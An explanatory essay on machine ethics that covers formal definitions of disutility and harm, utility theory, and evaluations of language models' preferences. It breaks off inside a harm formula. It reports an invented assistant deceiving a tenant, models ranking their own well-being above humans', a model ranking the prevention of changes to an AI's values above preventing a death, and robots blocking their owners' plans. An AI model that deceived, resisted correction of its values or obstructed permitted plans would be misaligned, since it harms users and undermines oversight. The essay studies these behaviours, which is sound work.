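# Machine ethics by measurement: formal definitions of harm, disutility and deception for evaluating AI

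## Machine ethics and what it means to mathematise a moral concept

Machine ethics is the study of how to make artificial agents behave ethically and how to tell whether they do. In their 2011 essay collection *Machine Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson distinguish the field, which concerns the machine's own conduct, from the ethics of people who use machines, where users are responsible for preventing misuse.

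In the early years, most researchers in the field worked on building machines that behave ethically. Evaluating whether a machine does so became a large subject only after about 2020, and it requires a way to count, which builders could often postpone. Anyone who reports that one AI model deceives people more than another must first decide what counts as a deception. Turning a concept into something observable that people can count or score is called operationalisation. Researchers have written definitions of this kind for harm, deception and disutility, which is a loss of utility, the economist's number for how good an outcome is for someone.

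### Rules for machines

The best-known rules for machines come from a 1942 short story in which Isaac Asimov gave robots three laws. A robot must not injure people or stand by while they come to harm; it must obey human orders unless that would break the first law; and it must protect itself unless that would break either of the first two. In *A Question of Responsibility*, Waldrop (1987) called for a theory and practice of machine ethics in the spirit of those laws, and historians of the field usually trace the name "machine ethics" to that article.

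Asimov's laws work badly as practical rules. The philosopher James Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), pointed out that the first law might oblige robots to roam the world preventing harm, and that a robotic personal assistant might block many of its owner's plans because they carry some risk. Asimov himself showed a different fault in his story *The Bicentennial Man* (1976), as retold in a Scientific American article. Bullies order a robot to dismantle itself; the second law compels it to obey, and the first forbids any self-defence that would hurt them. Much of the trouble in Moor's example arises because the first law leaves "harm" undefined, so it is unclear whether a small risk counts, or a risk that the person has chosen.

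Moor also distinguished four kinds of ethical agent. An ethical impact agent is any machine whose actions have good or bad consequences, such as a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. The designers of an implicit ethical agent have built ethical considerations, usually about safety or security, into its hardware or program. A cash machine, for example, must pay out the right amount. An explicit ethical agent can process ethical information about many kinds of situation and work out a reasonable answer when principles conflict. A full ethical agent also has consciousness, intentionality and free will; the standard example is a normal adult human. Moor recommended that researchers aim for explicit ethical agents and evaluate them empirically, situation by situation, since a robot might decide well in some matters and badly in others.

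Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, tried to build one. Anderson and Anderson (2007), in *Machine Ethics*, an article that shares its main title with their later book, began from the theory that looks easiest to compute. Hedonistic act utilitarianism holds that the right action is the one that produces the most pleasure on balance, counting everyone equally, and they wrote it as a formula:

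total net pleasure = Σ (intensity × duration × probability)

The sum includes everyone the action affects. Intensity might range from −2 to 2, and duration might be measured in days. An action that gives one person mild pleasure (1) for four days with certainty, and another person strong displeasure (−2) for three days with probability 0.5, scores 4 − 3 = 1. The machine computes this total for every available action and picks the action with the highest one.

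The Andersons replaced the formula because it can justify sacrificing one person for a greater total and leaves out what people deserve. They turned to a theory of *prima facie* duties, which bind unless a stronger duty overrides them, and focused on a single medical dilemma. A competent adult refuses a recommended treatment, and a health-care worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The relevant duties are to respect the patient's autonomy, avoid harm and promote the patient's welfare. For each version of the case, the Andersons scored how far each action satisfied or violated each duty. They then had a learning program derive a general principle from these scores and the answers on which they believed ethicists agreed. In *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, published in Philosophy Now, they credit the philosopher John Rawls with the idea of generalising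 from intuitions about particular cases, testing the result on further cases, and repeating the process.

*Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 49 papers describing 48 ethical machines. Most worked top-down, meaning that the designers chose an ethical theory and programmed it in, and logical reasoning was the most common technique. Only about a tenth relied purely on learning. The survey left out most work without an explicit ethical theory, so it probably overstates the dominance of rules. No machine used virtue ethics alone. Tolmeijer and colleagues suggest that a theory about character is hard to interpret in an application, whereas general rules are fairly easy to encode. If so, ease of coding influenced which parts of ethics were implemented.

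They also found that over half of the authors either did not evaluate their system or did so only informally, such as by giving a few example scenarios in which it behaved as expected. There were no benchmarks (shared sets of test cases for comparing systems) and no consensus on what the correct output would be.

### From building rules to scoring behaviour

Large language models changed what machine ethics studies, because nobody can read a model's rules from its code. Developers write down principles for their models, but training is the only way to instil those principles, and it may fail. To find out how a model behaves, researchers have to give it cases and examine its output.

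The ETHICS benchmark, which Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in 2021, was an early tool for measuring moral reasoning in language models. According to *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026), it covers five areas: justice, deontology (the ethics of duty), virtue, utilitarianism and common sense. *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, collected 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models, with two from 2020, three from 2021, four from 2022, fourteen from 2023, 34 from 2024 and twelve from 2025, when the search ended in July. It puts the doubling time at just over 14 months. That figure is rough because the first year had only two papers, but the number of papers per year clearly rose through 2024.

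In all but one of these papers, the researchers ask models for verdicts on moral cases, and in 52 of them (75%) they compare the answers with a reference standard, such as the judgments of experts or paid annotators. Whether moral questions have right answers is disputed. A more immediate difficulty for measuring harm and deception is that a verdict on someone else's dilemma is evidence only of what a model can recognise as wrong. Snoswell and colleagues stress that a model's grasp of moral concepts does not predict whether its own behaviour will conform to them. A model might label every lie in a test set correctly and still lie to a customer. To catch that, the evaluator has to apply the concept of a lie consistently to thousands of the model's own outputs, which takes a definition that leaves very little to personal judgment.

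### Replacing a concept with a more exact one

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called making such definitions explication, and gave the fullest account of it in 1950. Explication replaces a vague or ambiguous concept with a more exact one for some purpose. The new concept need not match the old one in every case.

Temperature is the model example. People first sort things as warm or not warm, then compare them ("warmer than"), and finally measure them in degrees. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* gives a more recent and largely uncontroversial example. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union defined a planet as a body that orbits the Sun, has enough mass to pull itself into a nearly round shape, and has cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. This definition excluded Pluto but kept the other eight familiar planets, so it preserved most of the old usage while revising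 part of it.

Carnap gave four criteria for a good explication, each a matter of degree. The new concept should be exact. It should be similar to the old one, at least in the uses that matter for the purpose at hand. It should be fruitful, which for Carnap meant chiefly that it helps in stating general laws and connects with established theories. If several candidates meet these criteria equally well, the simplest is best. The criteria can conflict. Biologists gave up some similarity when they stopped counting whales as fish, and gained a more useful classification. But an explication can give up too much similarity. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) illustrates this with a deliberately absurd definition of intelligence as the time a person needs to run 100 metres, which is exact and simple but has nothing to do with what people mean by intelligence.

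An explication is therefore better or worse for a purpose, never simply correct, and one everyday word may need several. Carnap's own work on confirmation, the relation between a scientific hypothesis and the evidence for it, is an example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* supplement on Carnap describes two notions that he separated. In the first sense, evidence E confirms a hypothesis H if the probability of H given E, written P(H | E), exceeds some fixed threshold. In the second, E confirms H if it raises the probability of H, so that P(H | E) is greater than P(H), and the difference P(H | E) − P(H) can serve as a measure of how much. Suppose an experiment raises the probability of a hypothesis from 0.1 to 0.3. The increase is 0.2, but the hypothesis is still probably false. A scientist who says that the experiment "confirmed" it could be right in one sense and wrong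 in the other. The philosopher Carl Hempel had shown that several plausible principles about confirmation together imply that every statement confirms every other, and Carnap traced this paradox to premises that used the word in different senses.

A moral word such as "harm" can be made exact in more than one way. *Measuring the right thing* (2025), which discusses the choice of metrics for assessing AI systems, distinguishes a broad concept such as justice from more specific conceptions of it, such as retributive or procedural justice, and treats choosing a metric as choosing among conceptions. *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (2026) makes a similar point about feasible computation. Formalising that notion often sharpens one use of it to the detriment of others, and the person formalising it has to decide which use to sharpen. Two exact definitions of harm may therefore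 classify the same case differently without a mathematical error in either.

Peter Strawson objected that the method is evasive, since to replace the concept that gave rise to a philosophical problem is "to change the subject". Carnap answered that many such problems arise only because ordinary language is vague or ambiguous, so nothing of value is lost when a clearer question replaces them. That seems right for "planet" but is less convincing for "harm". People who complain that an AI system harmed them are using the word as they already understand it, and a score labelled "harm" matters because of that understanding. If the definition strays too far from it, the score may still be useful, but it no longer bears on the complaint. Similarity to the ordinary concept therefore deserves more weight for moral concepts than it gets in astronomy, and the natural way to check it is to test a definition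 on cases where people already have firm opinions.

### The basic tools

Formal definitions of disutility, harm and deception draw on a small stock of devices.

**Utility** is a number that represents how good an outcome is for a person, or how strongly the person prefers it. If a commuter's utility is 0.8 for a journey with a seat and 0.3 for a journey standing, the seat is worth 0.5 to her. When the outcome is uncertain, expected utility is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. An even chance of a seat has an expected utility of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55. People sometimes prefer what is bad for them, so a definition that uses utility must specify whether the number represents what is good for a person or what the person prefers. Adding different people's utilities also assumes that they are measured on the same scale.

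A **structural causal model** is a set of variables together with equations that say how each variable depends on others. A smoke alarm makes a small one:

alarm sounds = smoke is present AND battery is charged

sleeper wakes = alarm sounds

The equations record the direction of cause and effect, which a table of correlations does not. Charging the battery can set off the alarm when there is smoke, but shaking the sleeper awake has no effect on the battery.

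A **counterfactual** is what would have happened had something been different, all else being as it was. Suppose there was smoke one night, the battery was flat and the sleeper did not wake, and we want to know whether she would have woken if the battery had been charged. The model computes the answer in three steps. First, it keeps the facts of the actual night that the change would not have affected, here the smoke. Second, it sets the battery to "charged". Third, it recomputes the rest, so the alarm sounds and she wakes. The calculation has to start from the facts of the particular case because on a night without smoke the same change makes no difference. The answer also depends on the equations being right, and these leave out factors such as whether she was wearing earplugs.

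An **LLM judge** is a language model that labels or scores another model's output. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses one to test whether models will contradict their own beliefs under pressure. If a model is asked about the US poverty rate in 2020, the judge records the figure its reply commits to, or none if the reply hedges with a phrase like "some people say". An ordinary program then compares the answers, because an LLM judge proved unreliable at comparing them directly. On 150 examples that the researchers also labelled by hand, the automated result agreed with theirs 86.4% of the time. Ren and colleagues add that earlier tests in game-like settings do not directly measure lying.

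### The letting case

This invented example is small enough to work through by hand under each definition. A prospective tenant asks an AI assistant that answers questions about a flat to let whether the flat is warm. The assistant knows the heating is broken. It replies, "residents love how cosy it is", and she signs the lease.

Her probability that the heating works was 0.5 before the reply and is 0.9 after it, although the reply does not mention the heating.

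If the assistant had answered honestly, the tenant would have taken another flat. Another possibility is that the conversation never took place. The tenant's and landlord's utilities in each case are as follows, with higher numbers better for that person.

| What happens | Tenant | Landlord |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant misleads her and she signs | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| The assistant answers honestly and she takes another flat | 0.7 | 0.4 |
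| No conversation takes place | 0.5 | 0.4 |

All of these numbers are assumed, and so is the assistant's knowledge that the heating is broken. An evaluator of a real system would have to find evidence for each.

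## Disutility as a sum of losses in well-being

Of the three concepts, disutility takes the least mathematics. Suppose an AI system does *a* when it could have done *b*, and write uᵢ(a) and uᵢ(b) for person i's utility in each case. Her disutility from *a*, compared with *b*, is

dᵢ = uᵢ(b) − uᵢ(a)

A positive result is a loss and a negative one is a gain. For a group, the evaluator gives each person a weight wᵢ and adds:

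D = Σ wᵢ × dᵢ

In the letting case, misleading the tenant instead of answering honestly gives her a disutility of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 and the landlord a disutility of 0.4 − 0.9 = −0.5, which is a gain. With both weights at 1, the sum is −0.1, so the misleading reply causes no net disutility, although the tenant ends up in a cold flat. Adding the utilities directly gives the same ranking, with 1.2 for the misleading reply and 1.1 for the honest one. If the tenant's weight is w and the landlord's stays at 1, the sum is 0.4w − 0.5, which is positive when w exceeds 1.25. The definition does not fix w, so a modest disagreement about the tenant's weight can decide whether the deception counts as bad.

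A yes-or-no label for whether someone ended up worse off requires no weights, but it discards the size of the loss. Suppose one assistant misleads ten tenants who each lose 0.4, and another misleads thirty who each lose 0.02. The first assistant causes a total loss of 4 and the second 0.6, yet a count of labels would rate the second three times as bad. The label also fails to separate the two replies in the letting case, because honesty also leaves someone worse off, namely the landlord, who loses 0.5 compared with deception. Whether he has a complaint about that depends on the baseline for harm to one person, which needs its own definition.

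### What the loss is a loss of

Philosophers disagree about what makes a life go well, and the disagreement affects what an evaluator should measure.

Hedonists hold that only experience counts toward well-being, so a loss is suffering or lost pleasure. The Andersons based their first formula on this theory. Preference theorists hold that a person loses well-being when she does not get what she wants, whether or not she notices. Objective-list theorists hold that some things, such as health, knowledge and friendship, are good for people regardless of how they feel about them or whether they want them.

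The three theories often lead to the same conclusion. A tenant with broken heating who shivers through January suffers, has not got what she wanted, and may fall ill. But if she rents the flat only from May to September and never tries the heating, she feels no cold and so has no loss under hedonism. She still has one under the desire theory, because she wanted a flat with working heating and did not get one. If instead she grew up in cold houses and neither minds the cold nor wants it gone, but the damp is slowly damaging her lungs, then until symptoms appear she has a loss only under the objective list theory.

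Each theory has a standard difficulty. Robert Nozick imagined a machine that would give people any experiences they liked. Many people would refuse to plug in for life, which suggests that they care about more than experience. Preferences can rest on false beliefs, as when the tenant wants to sign the lease because the assistant has misled her, so many preference theorists count only the preferences people would have if they knew the relevant facts. An objective list avoids both problems, but someone has to choose what goes on it, and the people it covers may reject those choices.

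The choice of theory also determines what data to collect. A hedonist would ask tenants how they feel, a preference theorist would study what they choose when well informed, and an objective-list theorist would measure room temperatures and health. Most of the mathematics of utility comes from the study of preferences, and its central result concerns choices under risk.

### A scale for one person

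In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to get numbers from a person's ranking of options. The ranking has to cover lotteries, which are sets of outcomes that each have a probability, and it must meet four conditions. First, the person can compare any two lotteries. Second, her ranking is transitive, meaning that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C. Third, it is continuous, meaning that if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good for her as B. Fourth, it satisfies independence, meaning that if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a gamble with some chance of A to the same gamble with B in place of A.

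If a ranking meets these conditions, there is a utility function u such that she ranks one lottery at least as high as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high. *Measure of Morality* (2025) sets out this theorem, including the clause, important for disutility, that u is unique only up to a positive affine transformation. That is, multiplying all of a person's utilities by the same positive number and adding a constant gives new numbers that represent her preferences equally well.

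The zero and the unit of the tenant's utility scale are arbitrary. Her utility is 0.3 if the assistant misleads her, 0.7 if it answers honestly and 0.5 if no conversation takes place. The 0.5 means she would be indifferent between having no conversation and an even chance of the other two outcomes, since 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.5. Multiplying each utility by 100 and adding 20 gives 50 for being misled, 90 for an honest answer and 70 for no conversation, which is still exactly halfway between the other two. Changing the scale preserves the ratios between differences, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but not the ratios between the utilities themselves, so it makes no sense to say that she is "twice as well off" in one outcome as in another.

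### Why two people's scales do not line up

The theorem applies to one person's ranking at a time. It yields separate scales for the tenant and the landlord, each with its own arbitrary unit, and nothing in either ranking relates one scale to the other.

Halving the landlord's utilities turns his 0.9 into 0.45 and his 0.4 into 0.2, and the new numbers represent his preferences exactly as well as the old ones. The totals are now 0.75 for misleading the tenant and 0.9 for honesty, so honesty ranks higher, though no fact about either person has changed. Halving his numbers has the same effect on the ranking as doubling the tenant's weight.

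Economists have long disagreed about whether anything could settle how one person's utility compares with another's. Kenneth Arrow wrote in 1951 that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) contrasts this remark with John Harsanyi's view, four years later, that people's utilities can be meaningfully compared and added. People make such comparisons constantly in everyday life, and few would hesitate to judge that a broken leg is worse for one person than a stubbed toe is for another. But these judgments cannot be derived from people's choices between lotteries, so they need some other basis.

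One common convention sets each person's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1. This treats someone who could lose a parking space as having as much to lose as someone who could lose their life. The Nash social welfare function instead multiplies utilities, measuring each from a bad reference outcome set at zero. If zero marks such an outcome for both people in the letting case, misleading the tenant scores 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 and honesty scores 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, so honesty ranks higher. Halving the landlord's utilities no longer affects the ranking, since it halves both products, but moving his zero could.

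*Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) shows that the weighted sum and the Nash product both arise from adding up comparable utilities, and differ only in the unit implicitly used to compare them. An evaluator who picks an aggregation rule therefore also picks a standard for comparing people's utilities, perhaps without noticing.

### Harsanyi's argument for adding

Even if people's utilities are comparable, adding them needs a justification. Jeremy Bentham told his readers to sum the good and bad tendencies of an act over everyone it affects. But neither he nor John Stuart Mill offered much argument for summing in particular, as Greaves points out in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. Harsanyi tried to supply such an argument with his 1955 aggregation theorem.

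The theorem assumes a fixed population and ranks lotteries both by how good they are for each person and by how good they are overall.

- For each person, the ranking of lotteries obeys the axioms of expected utility theory.
- The overall ranking obeys the same axioms.
- If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall; and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. This is the *ex ante* Pareto principle, "ex ante" because it applies before anyone knows how the lottery will turn out.

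It follows that the overall value of an outcome x is a weighted sum of individual utilities:

W(x) = Σ aᵢ × uᵢ(x) + b

where every aᵢ is positive and b is a constant. No premise mentions addition, so it is worth seeing where it comes from. If two lotteries give each person the same expected utility, the Pareto principle makes them equally good overall. Overall value therefore depends only on the list of individual utilities. Now take an even chance of x or y. By the expected-utility axioms its value lies exactly halfway between the value of x and the value of y, both for each person and overall, and other mixtures behave in the same way. A function that always preserves mixtures like this is linear, which is to say a weighted sum plus a constant.

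*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that if the Pareto principle nearly holds, the overall ranking is still close to a weighted sum. Anyone who objects to adding up well-being therefore has to reject a premise on the basis of more than small exceptions, or dispute what the conclusion means.

One serious objection to the premises is Peter Diamond's 1967 argument that the overall ranking should not obey the expected-utility axioms, because they don't account for the fairness of procedures. If two patients need the same kidney equally badly, tossing a coin has the same expected total as giving it to either one outright, yet most people think the coin toss is fairer. A defender of the theorem can answer that losing without having had a chance is bad for a patient and should count in her utility. This reply works, but it makes utilities depend on how an outcome came about,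 which makes them harder to measure.

The Pareto principle faces an objection from equality. Imagine a coin toss that gives one of two people a good life and the other a bad one. A second toss gives either both people a good life or both a bad one. Each person has the same prospects in both tosses, so the principle ranks the tosses as equally good. Someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself will prefer the second.

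The Pareto principle has a further problem when people are deceived. Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont, whose argument Greaves reports, accept that people have the final word on their own tastes but not on matters of fact. When the tenant signs, she believes the flat is probably warm and prefers signing to looking elsewhere. The landlord also prefers that she sign. If the individual rankings record each person's preferences given their beliefs, the principle implies that signing is better overall, even though the lie produced the tenant's preference. To keep the theorem from justifying successful deceptions, an evaluator has to rank the outcomes using accurate probabilities rather than the victim's.

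### What the numbers mean

Amartya Sen and later John Weymark accepted Harsanyi's mathematics but disputed its interpretation. Utilitarians want to add up well-being, whereas Harsanyi adds up von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. These are numbers assigned to outcomes so that ranking gambles by their expected value matches a person's preferences, and it needs a further argument to show that they also measure that person's well-being.

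The tenant's utility of 0.5 for having no conversation means that she is indifferent between that outcome and an even chance of outcomes with utilities 0.3 and 0.7. Perhaps having no conversation is halfway between those two outcomes in well-being. Or perhaps it is closer to the worse one, with a well-being of 0.4, and she accepts it in place of the gamble because she dislikes risk. Her choices are the same in both cases. If the second description is true, adding her utility to the landlord's does not add up their well-being, and Harsanyi has not defended utilitarianism.

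Harsanyi found the objection baffling. He replied that if social decisions ought to maximise a sum of these utilities, then refusing to call them measures of welfare is an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". Sen wrote an imaginary dialogue in which one speaker asks what any other welfare numbers could stand for, and the second answers that they reflect the views he has formed by introspection about people's "welfare levels and gaps".

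Greaves largely sides with Harsanyi, arguing that before decision theory "well-being" did not refer to one precise quantity. Utilitarians could rank outcomes for a person but had no settled way to tell whether one improvement was twice as large as another. On this view, Harsanyi had no exact prior notion to confuse with utility. He proposed a way to make a vague notion exact and then asked whether utilitarianism, so understood, was true. Carnap called this explication, and Sen and Weymark's complaint resembles Strawson's charge that explication changes the subject.

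*Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) considers a second kind of utility, which Franz Alt defined without reference to gambles, and proves that the two kinds coincide in a setting where the utilitarian theorems for both hold. That would close the gap Sen identified. But the proof works because one of Harsanyi's axioms is much stronger than it looks, so a critic may now prefer to reject that axiom. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), Weymark conceded that he and Sen had overlooked a feature of expected utility theory, but he did not think it settled the normative question.

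Greaves's argument seems right about the history of the word, but it is less helpful to someone measuring the effects of an AI system, who must still decide whether a cautious tenant's dislike of gambling should affect the measured size of her loss. The argument also doesn't supply the weights. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, first published in 1991, Weymark describes Harsanyi's results as supporting "weighted utilitarian" rules, and Greaves agrees that they establish no more than that. The theorem is compatible with giving the tenant a weight of 1 or 2, and these weights lead to opposite verdicts on the assistant.

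### Whose gain pays for whose loss

John Rawls objected to adding gains and losses across people at all. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he argued that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons", because it extends a principle that is sensible for one person to a whole society. A patient puts up with an hour at the dentist because she herself will be free of toothache afterwards, but the tenant gets nothing for her cold winter, since the benefit goes to the landlord.

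In a second argument, Harsanyi imagined an observer who has an equal chance of turning out to be anyone affected, and asked what she would choose out of rational self-interest. In the letting case, her expected utility is (0.3 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.6 if the assistant misleads the tenant and (0.7 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.55 if it is honest, so she would choose deception. Harsanyi argued that she has taken everyone seriously, since she might be any of them. Rawls also used a choice made in ignorance of one's own position, but argued that people in it would protect themselves against the worst outcome. Under that rule, known as maximin, honesty is the better choice because the worst-off person has 0.4 instead of 0.3.

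The drawback of maximin is that it would give up any gain to the better-off to avoid the smallest loss to the worst-off. Prioritarians compromise by still adding up gains and losses but giving more weight to people who are badly off. This can produce the verdict most people want in the letting case, but it does not fully answer Rawls's objection, because at any fixed weight a large enough gain to the landlord still outweighs the tenant's loss. With a weight of 2 on the tenant, a gain to the landlord of more than 0.8 would be enough. People who think the assistant must not deceive her, whatever the total, need a constraint on what it may do rather than a different weight.

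### Learning utilities from comparisons

All these calculations used utilities that somebody had written down. There are too many real outcomes to assign each a utility by hand, so researchers train models to estimate the utilities from comparisons.

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the ETHICS benchmark, which includes an early large attempt to rank scenarios by well-being. For its utilitarianism task, paid workers wrote pairs of short scenarios and ranked them by how pleasant a typical American would find them if they were the person involved. Other workers ranked them again, and the researchers dropped pairs on which people substantially disagreed, leaving about 23,000. In one pair, a woman learns that she has cancer, and the workers ranked learning this on her birthday as less bad than learning it on her wedding day.

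A language model then learns a function U that gives each scenario a number. If people ranked s₁ above s₂, the training loss for that pair is

loss = −log σ(U(s₁) − U(s₂)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

If the model gives both scenarios the same utility, the loss is 0.69. If it rates the better one 2 units higher, the loss falls to 0.13, and if it rates the better one 2 units lower, the loss rises to 2.13. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average loss. The loss depends only on the difference between the two utilities, so adding a constant to every utility doesn't change it.

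Hendrycks and colleagues scored only whether a model ordered each pair correctly, partly because utilities have no natural zero or unit. The best model ordered 81.9% of pairs correctly on the ordinary test and 67.4% on a harder one, from which they had filtered out easy cues. Guessing would get 50%. The scores of these 2020 models are of historical interest, but the reason the learned utilities went wrong still applies. One model gave "My cup is half full" a utility of 0.2 and "My cup is half empty" −1.7. It gave winning $100,000 a utility of 15.2 and winning $101,000 a utility of 14.9, and it rated the death of everyone on Earth as better than a severe car accident.

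A model can order most pairs correctly and still make errors like these. This is a serious gap for disutility, because summing losses requires their sizes, which a test of ordering does not check. The workers also ranked pleasantness, so even a perfect score would only show that the model had learned one theory of well-being for one country's typical person.

### Fitting utilities to a model's own choices

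Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked models what they would prefer and fitted a utility function to the answers, rather than training a model to predict what people find pleasant. The resulting function describes the model's preferences and does not estimate anyone's well-being, though it might show that a model attaches little importance to some people's losses.

They used 500 outcomes described in a sentence each, from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and 23 language models. Each question presented two outcomes as options A and B and required a one-letter answer. The researchers generally asked each question ten times and also swapped the order of the options. They then assumed that each outcome's utility varies from one occasion to the next around an average μ with spread σ. On this assumption the probability of choosing x over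 y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are 1.0 and 0.2 and both spreads are 0.5, the model should choose x about 87% of the time. A fitting program looks for the averages and spreads that best match the observed choices.

Larger models gave more coherent answers. Among the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. They also valued lotteries closer to the expected utility of the possible outcomes. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, they named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

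The result that drew the most attention was the rate at which models exchanged one good for another. For each kind of good, such as lives saved in a given country, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a utility curve U(N) = a ln N + b, where N is the quantity, and then found the quantities at which two goods had equal utility. By this method, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, valued one Japanese life as much as roughly ten American lives. It also ranked its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. It might deny having such preferences if asked directly.

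The researchers also tried to change a model's preferences. They simulated a citizens' assembly by having a language model answer each question as six Americans with profiles drawn from census data, then trained a small model to match the votes. The small model's agreement with the majority on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. This shows that developers can move fitted preferences toward a target, but because no actual citizens took part, it doesn't show whether the target represents what the public wants.

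### Do the fitted preferences stay put?

Forcing a model to choose may create preferences that it would not otherwise express. Mazeika and colleagues noticed that when a model had no clear preference, it often picked the same letter, "A" or "B", regardless of which outcome the letter labeled. They treated this as indifference and averaged over both orders. The fitted utilities then predicted held-out choices better, which supports their reading. But *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reports that GPT-4o valued lives equally across nationalities when it was given a neutral option, which suggests that the format accounted for much of the ten-to-one rate. In the same paper, five models were given 180 opinion-survey questions, with changes only to the order of the answers or to whether the model had to reply with a number or in words. The resulting shifts were often larger than the typical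 difference between countries among human respondents.

Mazeika and colleagues had checked for some effects of this kind and found that GPT-4o's utilities barely changed when they translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors or placed the questions after long passages of software code. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues argue in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) that these checks varied the wording but not the task. They had five models choose among the same 50 outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and also with no task. The broad order stayed similar, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts, so models still preferred saving a life to receiving money and receiving money to being in debt. But 60.8% of outcomes changed rank between at least two contexts. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay,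 it ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing a death in six of seven world regions. It did so for none of the regions when it was writing a news article or a Reddit post, or had no task.

Trhlik and colleagues also report that exchange rates shifted by a factor of 2.47 for the median pair of outcomes. They calculate these rates by dividing one fitted utility by another, with "no change" set at zero, whereas Mazeika and colleagues looked for quantities of equal value. The figure needs care because a ratio of utilities becomes erratic when the denominator is near zero, and because the largest of five noisy estimates will exceed the smallest even if the true rate has not changed. The changes in rank avoid the first problem and are better evidence that context matters.

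Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values*, object that a utility function is easy to fit, because some set of numbers will always reproduce a finite set of choices that contains no cycles. A better test is whether the preferences extend sensibly to new cases. Ajayi and colleagues wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 unrelated outcomes. As an outcome improves, a model should prefer it to the same unrelated outcome at least as often as before. Across 16 model configurations, the preference rose without a reversal in only 59.5% of the seven-step sequences, with a range from 10.1% to 80.1%.

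When the models compared two versions directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time. The failures came when a third outcome was introduced. Larger models did not consistently do better. With reasoning switched off, the middle-sized GPT-5.4 model scored 54.1% and the largest 41.3%. Letting the models reason before answering raised these scores to 74.3% and 58.6%. The test is strict, since one changed answer in twenty can break a sequence, and most sequences followed a rising curve closely. The results are therefore evidence against exact coherence, but weaker evidence about whether the models have rough preferences, which they evidently do.

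The more pressing question about an AI system's conduct is whether fitted utilities predict what it does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first confirmed that utilities fitted to seven models predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then gave the models writing tasks framed as a competition, in which a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low if its entry won. LLM judges that could not see the prize compared the entries and preferred the one written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. Entries written when the model was urged to do its best won 76.8% of comparisons, so there was room for better work.

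The null result may partly reflect good training, since a conscientious human translator would work just as well if the proceeds went to a charity they liked less. The models did write worse entries when the prize was plainly harmful, and those entries won only 40.5% of comparisons against entries with no stated prize. Still, a high fitted utility for an outcome does not guarantee that a model will act accordingly. A letting assistant might rank "a tenant is warm" far above "a landlord fills a flat" in forced choices and still mislead a tenant who asks about the heating.

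## Harm as a comparison with what would otherwise have happened

Harm concerns one person at a time, so a landlord's gain does not cancel a tenant's loss. The most widely accepted definition, the counterfactual comparative account, holds that an action harms a person if she would have been better off overall without it, and benefits her if she would have been worse off. A driver who runs a red light and breaks a pedestrian's leg harms her because she would otherwise have walked home uninjured. This is harm even if her life is still going well, because the account compares how she fares only with how she would have fared otherwise.

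Philosophers have found difficult cases for the account, especially those where causes compete or someone merely fails to help. But it is simple enough to turn into a formula, and *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) does this for AI systems that make decisions on someone's behalf. The formula compares the action with a default action, which the evaluator has to choose. The default might be a placebo for a new drug, or standard clinical practice for a negligent doctor.

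### The formula

Suppose an agent takes action a in context x, and outcome y follows. The harm to the person is

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y(ā) = y* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

where the sum runs over every outcome y* that might have occurred under the default.

The context x covers facts that the action cannot change, such as a patient's medical history. The default action is ā, and Y(ā) is the outcome it would have produced. U is the person's utility. P(Y(ā) = y* | a, x, y) is the probability that the default would have led to y*, given the actual action, context and outcome. This probability is calculated from a structural causal model, using the same three steps as in the smoke-alarm example. "max{0, …}" replaces any negative number with zero, so only shortfalls count as harm. Reversing the subtraction gives the benefit, b.

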